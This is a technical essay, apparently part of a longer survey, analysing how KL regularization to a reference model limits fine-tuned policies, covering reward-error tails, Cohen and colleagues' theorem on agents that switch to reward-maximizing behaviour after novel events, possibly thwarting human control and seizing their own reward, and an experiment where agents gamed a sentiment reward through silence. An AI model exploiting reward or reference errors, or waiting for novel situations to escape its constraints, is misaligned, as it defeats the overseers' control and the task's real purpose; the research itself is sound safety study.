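Tuning amplifies some errors and shrinks others. Suppose the used reference gives one top-scoring response slightly too much probability and another too little by the same amount. Z stays the same, and tuning multiplies the error by 1/Z. If the same error is between two of the lowest-scoring responses, tuning multiplies it by exp(−Φ_max)/Z, where Φ_max is the largest shortfall. This factor is never more than 1, because Z is an average of terms that are all at least exp(−Φ_max).

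Wang and Gorodetsky give sufficient conditions for an update to reduce the distance between two priors. Roughly, the priors should agree where the likelihood is high, differ mainly where it is low, and put little probability on the low region. For example, suppose a reference gives a bad response a probability of 10 percent instead of 5, and the response's reward is 5β lower than that of every other response. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.075 and 0.035 percent, so the error shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.04 and can matter less than an error that was too small to notice in the reference.

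The effect of an error about a high-scoring response also depends on how far tuning has already raised it. If p* is the tuned probability of the response, its log-odds are log[p*/(1 − p*)], and a log-error on that response adds directly to them. Differentiating gives

dp*/dδ = p*(1 − p*).

This sensitivity peaks at 0.25 when p* = ½ and approaches zero as p* approaches 0 or 1. Even a large relative error changes the tuned probability little if the response is still rare after tuning, and almost no probability is left to move if the response already dominates. A factor-of-two error changes the tuned probability by at most about 17 percentage points, whatever the reward.

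The table shows what happens when the reference model doubles the probability of the rare response from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Each successive row has a lower β, with the reward held fixed.

| Reward advantage | Tuned probability from 10⁻⁶ | Tuned probability from 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Actual amplification | 1/Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% | 0.030% | 148 | 148 |
| 10β | 2.2% | 4.2% | 20,600 | 21,550 |
| 14β | 55% | 71% | 160,000 | 546,000 |
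| 20β | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1,030 | 998,000 |

The bound is loosest in the last row. The error barely changes the policy there because the reward has overridden the reference, which is good only if the reward is right. If the reference should have kept the response rare, a tuned probability of 99.8 percent is as bad as 99.9 percent.

Repeated tuning has the same effect as a smaller β. If the tuned policy becomes the reference for another round with the same reward and β, the exponents add, so two rounds with an advantage of 10β give the same result as one round with 20β. The response that reached 2.2 percent in the first round reaches 99.8 percent in the second. Wang and Gorodetsky study such sequences, where each posterior serves as the next prior. Their bound on an early error includes the product of the constants from the later steps.

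Sprungk's upper bound shows that sensitivity *can* grow as Z shrinks. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, looked for lower bounds to show that it *must*. Their result for a changed prior requires Φ to have an upper limit under both priors, which is true whenever the rewards lie in a finite range. If the two references have the same Z, the result is

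TV(π*, π̂*) ≥ [exp(−Φ_max)/Z] × TV(π_ref, π̂_ref).

If the constants differ, the distance on the right becomes

|TV(π_ref, π̂_ref) − |Ẑ − Z|/(2Ẑ)|.

As Z shrinks, the worst possible error becomes more damaging, but a given error may become less so. Cvetković and Lie conclude that sensitivity will in general increase as Z approaches zero, since they divide by Z, but this is too strong for fine-tuning. With equal constants, the factor in front is the one for the lowest-scoring responses, which never exceeds 1, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any amplification. With unequal constants, it can guarantee a lot. In the 10β example, the guaranteed amplification is at least 10,300, about half the actual figure. But lowering β reduces exp(−Φ_max) as well as Z. At 20β, Z is smaller than at 10β, yet the guaranteed amplification is only about 500.

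Sprungk discusses a similar tension in Bayesian statistics, between the posterior's growing sensitivity to the prior and the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. The theorem implies, under suitable conditions, that with enough data the posterior concentrates on the truth for any prior that does not exclude the truth. Sprungk explains that both can hold because, for a continuous prior, an arbitrarily small change in total variation can remove all the probability from a small neighbourhood of the truth, and more data cannot restore it. A language model's responses are discrete, so removing the best one requires a change in total variation as large as its reference probability. As β approaches zero, 1/Z therefore levels off at the reciprocal of that probability, which is a million in the example. If the best response is one particular long text, this limit is far too high to be useful.

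### How a KL budget responds

The calculations above keep β fixed. A KL budget reacts much less to an error about a rare event. Let q be the probability of an event under the reference and p its probability under the tuned policy. Grouping the responses into those that belong to the event and those that don't cannot increase the KL divergence, so a policy with a budget of B nats must satisfy

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ B.

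The largest p that satisfies this is an upper bound for any reward. A policy can reach this bound by scaling up the probability of every response in the event by the same factor and scaling down the probabilities of the rest.

| Reference probability q | Ceiling with 1 nat | Ceiling with 10 nats | Fixed β, reward advantage of 18β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 52% | 6.2% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 76% | 98.5% |
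| 10⁻⁴ | 15.5% | 100% | 99.98% |

Suppose the intended reference gives the event a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the used reference gives it 10⁻⁶. Under the fixed penalty, the error multiplies the event's odds by a thousand and raises its probability from 6.2 percent to almost 100 percent. With a budget of one nat, the error raises the ceiling on that probability only from 5.9 to 9.5 percent, because the ceiling depends mainly on log(1/q), which falls from 20.7 to 13.8. Under the budget, the effective β also rises with q, which strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference. When the event is the only source of extra reward, the policy that uses the whole nat has a β of about one-eighteenth of the reward advantage at q = 10⁻⁹ and about one-twelfth at q = 10⁻⁶.

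The budget is robust to these errors partly because it offers little protection against rare events. Even with a perfect reference, one nat is enough to raise an event's probability from one in a billion to about 6 percent. If nothing else earns extra reward, the policy will use the whole nat to make the event more likely, however small the gain. Under a fixed penalty, by contrast, an advantage of 10β would raise the same event's probability only to about 0.002 percent.

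With larger KL budgets, the constraint can fail abruptly. Ten nats let a policy always produce an event that the reference produces once in 22,000 draws, so if an error raises an event's reference probability above that level, the constraint no longer stops the policy from producing it every time. A policy can reach ten nats on some prompts even with a budget of one nat, if that budget is an average over prompts, by using ten nats on a tenth of the prompts and none on the others.

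A fixed KL penalty is therefore the better safeguard when the reference is accurate about rare events and the reward for them is modest. A small KL budget limits the damage better when the reference may be wrong by orders of magnitude, but neither can ensure that an event's probability stays at one in a billion.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The bounds above apply only when the reward has an upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what KL regularization can guarantee when rewards have no upper limit and the reward model makes errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. In the paper, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error.

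Kwa and colleagues' result depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly very high rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. They prove that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

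The proof works by moving a small amount of probability onto extremely high rewards. Suppose that under the reference the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³. A policy that puts 1 percent of its probability on rewards above 1,000 adds about 15 to the average reward and has a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that puts one part in 100,000 on rewards above a million also adds about 15, but its divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, moving the probability to higher rewards doesn't reduce the divergence this way. If the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), both policies add about 10 to the average reward and have a divergence of about 10 nats. The policy has to make the outcome more likely by a factor that grows as fast as the outcome becomes rare, and under a light tail the logarithm of that factor grows about as fast as the reward.

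The sum Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) normalizes the exact solution. A heavy tail makes this sum infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists and the objective can rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also show that when V is light-tailed, its average cannot rise by much if the KL divergence is tiny. So if X is heavy-tailed and V is not, some policies have enormous measured reward, almost no divergence, and true utility no better than the reference's. But if both are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

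That last result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right when V is outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The errors are unbiased and light-tailed, but the average of V approaches zero as selection pushes U higher, because the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why over-optimization still occurs in experiments with light-tailed reward models.

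The theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could leave room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a KL budget. They argue that once the policy is getting large rewards from errors, it can gain more by making those errors more extreme, at the expense of quality, than by making them less frequent. The argument is informal and based on a toy model, but it suggests that budgets have a weakness the ceilings in the table don't show.

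### When the reference has the wrong tail

The tail condition concerns rewards on responses drawn from the reference, so the same reward model can have a light tail under one reference and a heavy tail under another. Kwa and colleagues' measurements are weak evidence of this. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and could not clearly tell whether the tail was heavy or light. On 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, which means a light tail. The comparison is confounded by length, because the random sequences were 1,024 tokens long and the Llama responses at most 133.

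A tiny error in total variation is enough to change the type of tail. Suppose rewards under the intended reference have the light tail e^(−x), but one time in a million the used reference draws from a distribution with the 1/x³ tail instead. The two models are at most 10⁻⁶ apart in total variation, but the used one is heavy-tailed. A policy that scales up the used reference's responses with rewards above 1,000, until they make up 1 percent of its output, has a divergence of only 0.29 nats from that reference. Those rewards average 1,500, which the light tail makes extremely unlikely, so the policy's divergence from the intended reference is about 14.9 nats. Policies that scale up rarer responses with higher rewards can have a divergence arbitrarily close to zero from the used reference while their divergence from the intended one stays near 15 nats. The monitored KL would then give no information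 about how far the policy was from the intended behaviour.

The reference model used in training can have a heavy tail where the intended one has a light tail only if the log-errors grow without limit in the tail. If every log-error were at most ε, no tail probability could change by more than a factor of e^ε, and a light tail would stay light. If instead the intended reference has the heavy tail and the one used does not, the KL penalty restrains reward-seeking more than the designer planned.

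Anyone testing for heavy tails should therefore sample from the model whose probabilities enter the penalty. That model is available, but sampling can miss rare responses. In the example above, 16,000 samples have only about a 1.6 percent chance of including one from the faulty part. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 7B-chat. Producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. The reference's log-probability for that sequence could be off by hundreds of nats, and the sequence would still not be worth producing. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out worse ones.

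Strictly speaking, a model with a limited context length cannot have heavy-tailed rewards, because it can produce only finitely many responses, so their rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over that range. Sprungk's bound still applies to such a distribution, but when r_max is very large, 1/Z can be so large that the bound is useless.

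Limiting the reward is the most direct remedy. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe, and by the earlier calculation, a reward with range R also keeps the amplification of any reference error below exp(R/β). But the limit can introduce another error. They give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips its reward, the agent has no incentive to reduce losses beyond the clipping point.

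## When the reference gives unwanted behaviour too much probability

A KL constraint can fail even when the reward is bounded. Cohen and colleagues (preprint 2024; Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence 2025) prove this for an agent whose utility always lies between 0 and 1 and whose reference model has learned by imitating trusted people. Although those people behave well, the imitator gives a little probability to things they would never do, and an optimizer can select for those things. Kwa and colleagues describe a different failure, which comes from the tail of the reward and can occur even when the reference is perfect.

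### Distance from the reference and distance from the people

Let τ be the trusted policy, and treat it as the intended reference, so that the log-error is δ(y) = log[π̂_ref(y)/τ(y)]. For any response, log(π/τ) is the sum of log(π/π̂_ref) and log(π̂_ref/τ). Averaging over the responses of the tuned policy π gives

KL(π||τ) = KL(π||π̂_ref) + E_π[δ].

Training code can estimate the first term on the right. The second is the average log-error on the tuned policy's behaviour, and computing it requires knowing τ. Suppose a policy always does something that has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the trusted policy and 10⁻⁴ under the reference. A developer with a KL limit of 10 nats would accept this policy because it is 9.2 nats from the reference, even though it is 20.7 nats from the trusted policy.

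If the reference never gave any response more probability than τ does, δ would never be positive, and a budget measured against the reference would hold against the people too. Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator with this property. Ordinary imitation training doesn't provide it, because it minimizes

KL(τ||π̂_ref) = −E_τ[δ],

which averages the log-error over what the people do. The overstatement in the example adds only about 0.0001 nats to this loss.

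More generally, suppose training has brought KL(τ||π̂_ref) down to κ nats. The reference can still give a probability of up to 1 − exp(−κ), which is about κ when κ is small, to something the people never do. A policy that does that thing every time can then have a KL divergence from the reference of only about log(1/κ) nats. With κ = 0.01 this is 4.6 nats, and each tenfold reduction in κ adds only 2.3. For it to exceed 20 nats, κ would have to be below about two billionths of a nat for a whole response. This is the worst case, in which all of the imitation error comes from one behaviour, but a designer who knows only κ can't rule it out.

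KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a tuned policy and a trusted policy can both be close to the reference without being close to each other. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two options, one of them forbidden. The trusted policy τ never takes the forbidden option. The reference π̂_ref takes it, say, 0.5 percent of the time, and the tuned policy π is identical to the reference. Then KL(π||π̂_ref) is zero and KL(τ||π̂_ref) is 0.005 nats, but KL(π||τ) is infinite. It is infinite if the reference gives the forbidden option any positive probability, however small the other two divergences are.

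The counterexample is less severe than the infinite divergence suggests, because the policy still avoids the forbidden option 99.5 percent of the time. Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(KL/2). If the tuned and trusted policies are both within 0.01 nats of the reference, no event can be more than about 14 percentage points likelier under one than under the other. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing at the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues targeted.

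### An imitator that cannot rule things out

The counterexample proves only that a gap is possible. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that such a gap remains even when the imitator learns as well as any imitator could.

Their imitator is Bayesian. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave, each of which gives a probability for the next action, and it assigns every hypothesis a prior weight. After each observed action it multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Its own prediction is a weighted average, which statisticians call a Bayesian mixture:

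ξ(next action | past) = Σ w(ν | past) ν(next action | past),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses ν and w(ν | past) is the current weight of each.

Suppose such an imitator has watched a teacher who always answers her pupils. One hypothesis is that she will always answer, and another is that she will answer until it first snows and never speak again. If the data contain no snow, both hypotheses predict every observed action equally well, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights. If the second hypothesis began with a thousandth of the weight of the first, it still has a thousandth when the snow arrives. A policy that falls silent at that moment incurs a KL penalty of log(1,001), or 6.9 nats. After the first silence, the imitator has discarded the hypothesis that she always answers, so further silence adds no penalty.

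The result depends on the prior weights. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, a prediction method from the 1960s that treats every computer program that can make predictions as a hypothesis. No computer can carry out the method exactly. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses start with far more weight than complicated ones, but every hypothesis starts with some weight. The theorem also uses description length, K(·), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has a short description, while a million random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

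### The theorem on novel situations

Cohen and colleagues model an agent's lifetime as one unbroken sequence of actions and observations, in which trusted people took the first k actions. The agent predicts the consequences of its actions with a Solomonoff mixture, and the value of a policy is its expected utility under those predictions. They measure the KL divergence over all the agent's remaining actions, in the worst case over what it might observe, which makes the constraint stricter than the usual average over prompts.

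The theorem assumes that an event E happens now for the first time. An event can be any property of the history so far. One of the paper's examples is that the next action will probably result in an email being sent to the White House.

Next, we choose a target v slightly below the highest achievable value. A short program can search through policies until it finds one, π_v, whose value is greater than v. The program needs a description of the utility function U and a stopping threshold, equal to v multiplied by the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far.

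Then take any hypothesis ν about the demonstrators and write a modified copy, which behaves exactly like ν until E happens and follows π_v afterwards. The copy is a valid program, so it is already among the imitator's hypotheses. It is longer than ν by at most

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × probability of the history) + d bits,

where the constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. The prior weight of the copy is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν. Because E is new, the two have made identical predictions about all the data, and the ratio of their weights has not changed. Every hypothesis has a copy of this kind, so the copies together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

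Once E has happened, all the copies predict the actions of π_v. The mixture must then give any sequence of later actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π_v gives it. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging over the actions of π_v leads to

KL(π_v||ξ) ≤ Δ log 2 nats.

The theorem as printed in the preprint divides Δ by log 2, whereas the proof supports multiplying by it. The printed limit is still correct, but it is about twice as high as necessary.

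The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behave or on how many actions remain. The number of remaining actions doesn't matter because the switch adds to the KL divergence only once, and the imitator then gives high probability to the new behaviour continuing. With Δ = 100 bits, a KL limit of 69 nats is enough for the agent to switch and keep up the new behaviour for the rest of its existence.

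The theorem only states that a policy like π_v exists, but that is enough to bound the value of the policy an exact optimizer finds. If the KL budget is at least Δ log 2, the best policy within the budget must be worth more than v. Under a fixed penalty, the best policy must be worth at least v − βΔ log 2, which is at most 0.07 below v on a utility scale from 0 to 1 when Δ = 100 and β = 0.001. The agent can also wait for the event, because the total KL is the divergence before the event plus the expected divergence after it. If the agent imitates the reference while it waits, it keeps nearly the whole budget for the switch.

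Whether this is dangerous depends on what a near-optimal policy does. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward to the maximum at every later step. They assume that only unsafe strategies like this can get near-maximal reward permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to recognize them. If the policies with the highest reward also had the highest true utility, the same theorem would be reassuring, because the agent could become excellent with only a small KL divergence from the reference model.

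The size of the constant also matters. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a Δ of about 14 bits, and a budget of 20 nats to about 29 bits, which is less than four bytes. Describing the utility function, the event and a search over policies in an ordinary programming language would take far more. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but its value depends on the programming language that defines description length. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. It would then show that a budget of 700 nats for the agent's whole existence fails, even if that existence lasts for billions of actions, but it would not show that a budget of 20 nats fails.

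Resets matter for similar reasons. An agent with one long, continuous history adds the KL divergence of the switch only once. A chatbot that starts every conversation with an empty history adds it again each time, and a separate limit on each conversation keeps it from carrying over unused KL divergence from earlier ones. The theorem is therefore more worrying for long-running agents with persistent memory than for a chatbot with a tight limit on every conversation.

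### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The number of demonstrated actions k does not appear in the bound, so more training data does not necessarily make larger KL budgets safe, even though it should make the imitator more accurate. More data has an effect mainly by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. An event already in the data can no longer trigger the switch, so the agent has to wait for one with a longer description.

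Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the amount of data, and even the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses the arrival of time step T as the event. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future time step with a short description.

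That proof allows the event to be so far in the future that the agent may no longer be running. The result is almost as discouraging for events that arrive soon. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2²⁰, and its exponent takes five binary digits to write. After a trillion steps, it is 2⁴⁰, and the exponent takes six. A million times more data therefore adds about one bit to the description of the event, or 0.7 nats to the bound.

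The number that stops the search can add more bits, because it depends on the probability of the entire history. That probability keeps shrinking as the history gets longer, and even its order of magnitude takes more bits to write down. For a history with ten million bits of surprise, the order of magnitude would take about 24 bits, plus some overhead. Cohen and colleagues note that one can choose v to make the number simple, but v is then somewhat further from the optimum.

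The imitator also can't learn from the many earlier novel events that didn't change the demonstrators' behaviour. Suppose the demonstrators have behaved normally through a thousand such events. The hypothesis that they will change at the 1,001st predicted this just as well as the hypothesis that they will never change, so it has lost no weight relative to it. People would call it far-fetched, but Solomonoff induction penalises it only for its extra length.

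Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison supports the claim that novelty never runs out, but not that a real imitator would give much probability to strange behaviour whenever something new happens.

### Why total variation is a worse constraint

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting the total variation distance from the reference, instead of the KL divergence, is worse for safety, even with a perfect reference. A policy that maximizes value within a limit on total variation makes only optimal actions more likely than the reference does. Unlike KL divergence, total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so a policy close to an accurate imitator of people would also be close to the people themselves.

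The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the limit raised the probability of a suboptimal action. Moving a small amount of probability from that action to an optimal one would increase the policy's value without increasing its distance from the reference, so the policy could not have been the best. Total variation measures only how much probability moves, regardless of how unlikely the new action was. With a limit of 0.05, the policy can take the highest-scoring action 5 percent of the time even if the trusted people never take it. If the highest-scoring actions are the dangerous ones, all of the added probability goes to them.

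A KL limit has its clearest advantage over a total variation limit when the reference gives an action zero probability, because a finite KL divergence rules that action out. The advantage is smaller for actions that are merely very rare. As calculated earlier, one nat can raise an event's probability from one in a billion to about 6 percent, roughly what a total variation limit of 0.06 would allow. KL regularization still concentrates less on the extremes, because it spreads the added probability over good and moderately good actions as well as the very best. An ordinary language model gives every token at least a little probability, so using one as the reference excludes no action completely.

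### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent that played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model with no training beyond pretraining, generated the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher. After each student reply, a separate sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply was. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the agent was trained to maximize the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

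The agent was a small network that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted Mixtral's token probabilities. At each token, it chose what fraction of the remaining KL budget to use, starting at about one-sixteenth, and mixed its own distribution with Mixtral's to match that amount. Training used PPO for six million steps, and the budget for each episode rose from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats during the first three million. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, which they took as a sign of insufficient optimization.

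The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so two empty replies earn as much as one perfectly cheerful reply. Empty exchanges also use few tokens, so more of them fit in an episode. With a KL budget of 20 nats, an agent could establish a pattern of mutual silence and also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of its budget to make silence more likely and had moderate success.

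Most of the agents' KL divergence from Mixtral came from the first few replies. After several empty turns, Mixtral also assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. Similarly, the KL divergence of the policy in the theorem comes almost entirely from a single switch in behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts to check whether the result was bad as well as strange. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with 95 percent confidence intervals in percentage points.

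| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. untuned Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% v. 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats v. untuned Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% v. 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% v. 85.7% (±4.0) |

The less optimized side won every comparison by a wide margin. The intervals match those expected from about 300 judgments per comparison, so they cover chance variation between transcripts. They don't cover mistakes by the judge or differences between training runs, and only three runs remained at each budget. An automated judge is probably adequate for deciding whether a conversation is better than a string of blanks, but its verdicts are little help in estimating how much harm the silence would do. Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic.

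One run in four failed to find the high-reward strategy and was discarded. Leaving it out makes sense for studying what a successful optimizer does with 10 nats, but the failure still matters as evidence about what training usually does.

### Total KL and KL per token

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets, which halved the allowance per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat agents. The 10-nat agents produced empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents produced them more often. The longer episodes just gave the agents more time after the switch. If the average KL per token determined how strange the behaviour looked, the agents would have moved closer to Mixtral.

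A fixed KL limit per token also allows a larger total the longer an agent runs, so a limit that looks strict can fail to constrain a long-running agent. At 0.001 nats per token, the total can reach 1,000 nats over a million tokens, which is more than the 693 nats in the theorem's bound for a Δ of 1,000 bits.

Fine-tuning for reasoning provides newer evidence that averages over tokens can mislead. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Even without KL regularization, the probabilities hardly changed at most token positions, often more than 80 percent and sometimes more than 98 percent of them. Yet the tuned models performed very differently from the originals. An average over all positions would therefore mostly reflect positions where little changed. The changes in that study were mostly improvements,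 so concentrated change is not in itself a sign of danger.

A limit on total KL divergence must also state the span it covers, because ten nats per reply is a very different limit from ten nats per conversation or per year of operation. Even a strict limit over the right span bounds only the policy's distance from the reference, and the reference still differs from the people it models by an average log-error of E_π[δ].

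### How much the experiment confirms

Cohen and colleagues infer that the 10-nat agents were further than 10 nats from the source of Mixtral's training data. They reason that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and that it is implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a pupil confiding in them. If they are right, Mixtral gives too much probability to silence, and the agents exploited the error.

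This step is crucial, and it rests on a guess. It is also simplest for an agent that is always silent, which the 10-nat agents were not. If an agent settles into silence in half of its conversations, its silence alone puts it more than 10 nats from the data only if teachers in the data do the same in fewer than about one in two billion conversations. For the 20-nat agents, even if they are always silent, the corresponding claim is that teachers are silent in fewer than one in 485 million conversations. These claims may be true, but they are much harder to judge by intuition than a rate of one in 22,000.

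Another explanation is that Mixtral imitated its training data accurately. Web text includes blank forms, worksheets and badly extracted transcripts, in which a speaker's label may have nothing after it. A model that reproduced this text faithfully would give silence some probability. The reference would still be a poor stand-in for a trusted teacher, but the cause would be the choice of data, so a better imitator of the same data would not fix the problem.

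Separate evidence suggests that language models make the kind of error Cohen and colleagues describe. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured the probabilities that models give to rare sequences in a controlled setting. The models gave too little probability to sequences from the language they had learned, especially rare ones, and too much to rare sequences altered to be ill-formed, which would be very unlikely in that language. However, the study predates current models, and ill-formed text is not the same as a simple strategy that earns a high reward.

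Measuring the overstatement directly is hard. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), ordinary sampling is computationally infeasible for harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Concluding with 95 percent confidence that an output is rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion samples in which it never appears. More efficient estimators exist, but some of them overestimate rare events. They also estimate only the model's probability in the ratio, and the trusted people's probability for the same behaviour remains unknown.

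### Does the theory describe real systems?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm, but defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that a problem in that setting should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. They cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian, but its training minimizes the same divergence from the data that a Bayesian imitator is designed to keep small.

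None of this establishes how much probability a trained network gives to the theorem's modified hypotheses. The proof assumes that the list of hypotheses includes every one of them at its full weight. A network with limited capacity might give far less probability to "behave normally until this event, then maximize reward", or it might give more because it generalizes badly in new situations. The silent teacher example doesn't show which is true, because the teacher's strategy is to continue an obvious pattern in the text and doesn't depend on any hypothesis about a novel event.

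The theorem also assumes that near-optimal policies have short descriptions, since a short program can specify the utility function and search for a good policy. Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't verify this. Silence probably did maximize the reward, but it happens to be a simple behaviour, and a policy with the same reward could have been complicated. The experiment does support the claims that an agent can exploit an imitator's small probabilities and that simple behaviours are the easiest to exploit.

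Cohen and Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, have since defended imitation without an optimizer. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) rejects six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. One of these, the "Simplicity of Optimality Argument", sounds close to the premise above. Rejecting it is compatible with accepting that premise, because an imitator that gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a billion will almost never carry it out. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for plans that earn a high reward and makes them more likely.

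One objection is that an agent that understands a new situation well enough to predict what will earn reward there should also be able to predict how people would normally behave. But rewards may cover situations that demonstrations don't, since a designer can recognize a won game or a cured disease even when no demonstrator has ever taken the steps that led to it. The objection is stronger against the theorem itself, because the agent's value estimates come from a mixture that is also uncertain about novel events. The theorem guarantees a policy that is near-optimal according to the agent's predictions. If those predictions are poor, the policy may depart from human behaviour and still fail to get the reward.

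The theory also applies only where developers use this kind of constraint. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Cohen and colleagues still write that all current cutting-edge language models are KL-regularized to a purely predictive base policy, which was too broad by then. InstructGPT's reference had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for reasoning models, omits the KL term. Its developers argue that the restriction is unnecessary because a reasoning model can move far from its starting point during training. Their reward comes from checking final answers, which avoids some of the flaws of a learned reward model. Without the penalty, there is no constraint for an overstated reference probability to weaken, although the starting model still affects which strategies training finds.

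For systems that keep the penalty, people disagree about how much it protects against reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. One answer to an informal forum question, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, gives the intuition that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans. In the exact theory, the penalty on a plan is proportional to the negative logarithm of its total probability under the reference, even if every sentence in it is fluent. The intuition can still be right if the reference gives each step toward a bad plan a reasonably high probability given the steps before it.

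*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems in a setting where the model could exploit the reward. Raising the weight of the KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but mostly by preventing useful learning as well. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of reinforcement learning was lost. Cohen and colleagues had the same difficulty with a constant penalty before they switched to a budget. The LeetCode result can't show whether an error in the reference was responsible, because a penalty that applies equally to hacks and better solutions would produce this trade-off even if the reference described human programmers perfectly.

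## When the reference gives behaviour too little probability

Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that underestimates probabilities, to stop an optimizer from exploiting an imitator's small probabilities. A low reference probability strengthens the penalty, and a probability of zero rules out a response regardless of its reward. This is useful for preventing dangerous behaviour, but reference models also underestimate the probability of good behaviour by accident, and the penalty then keeps the policy from learning it.

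### A deliberately pessimistic reference

This remedy relies on the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It weights hypotheses about the demonstrators as the Bayesian imitator does. It then selects a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, rather than averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses.

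To select the set, rank the hypotheses by current weight, with w₁ the largest. Hypothesis n is plausible if

w_n ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n),

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a threshold of 0.05 excludes only the hypothesis with weight 0.01, and a threshold of 0.005 excludes none. A smaller α therefore makes the imitator more cautious. The reference is

π̂_ref(a|past) = min ν(a|past),

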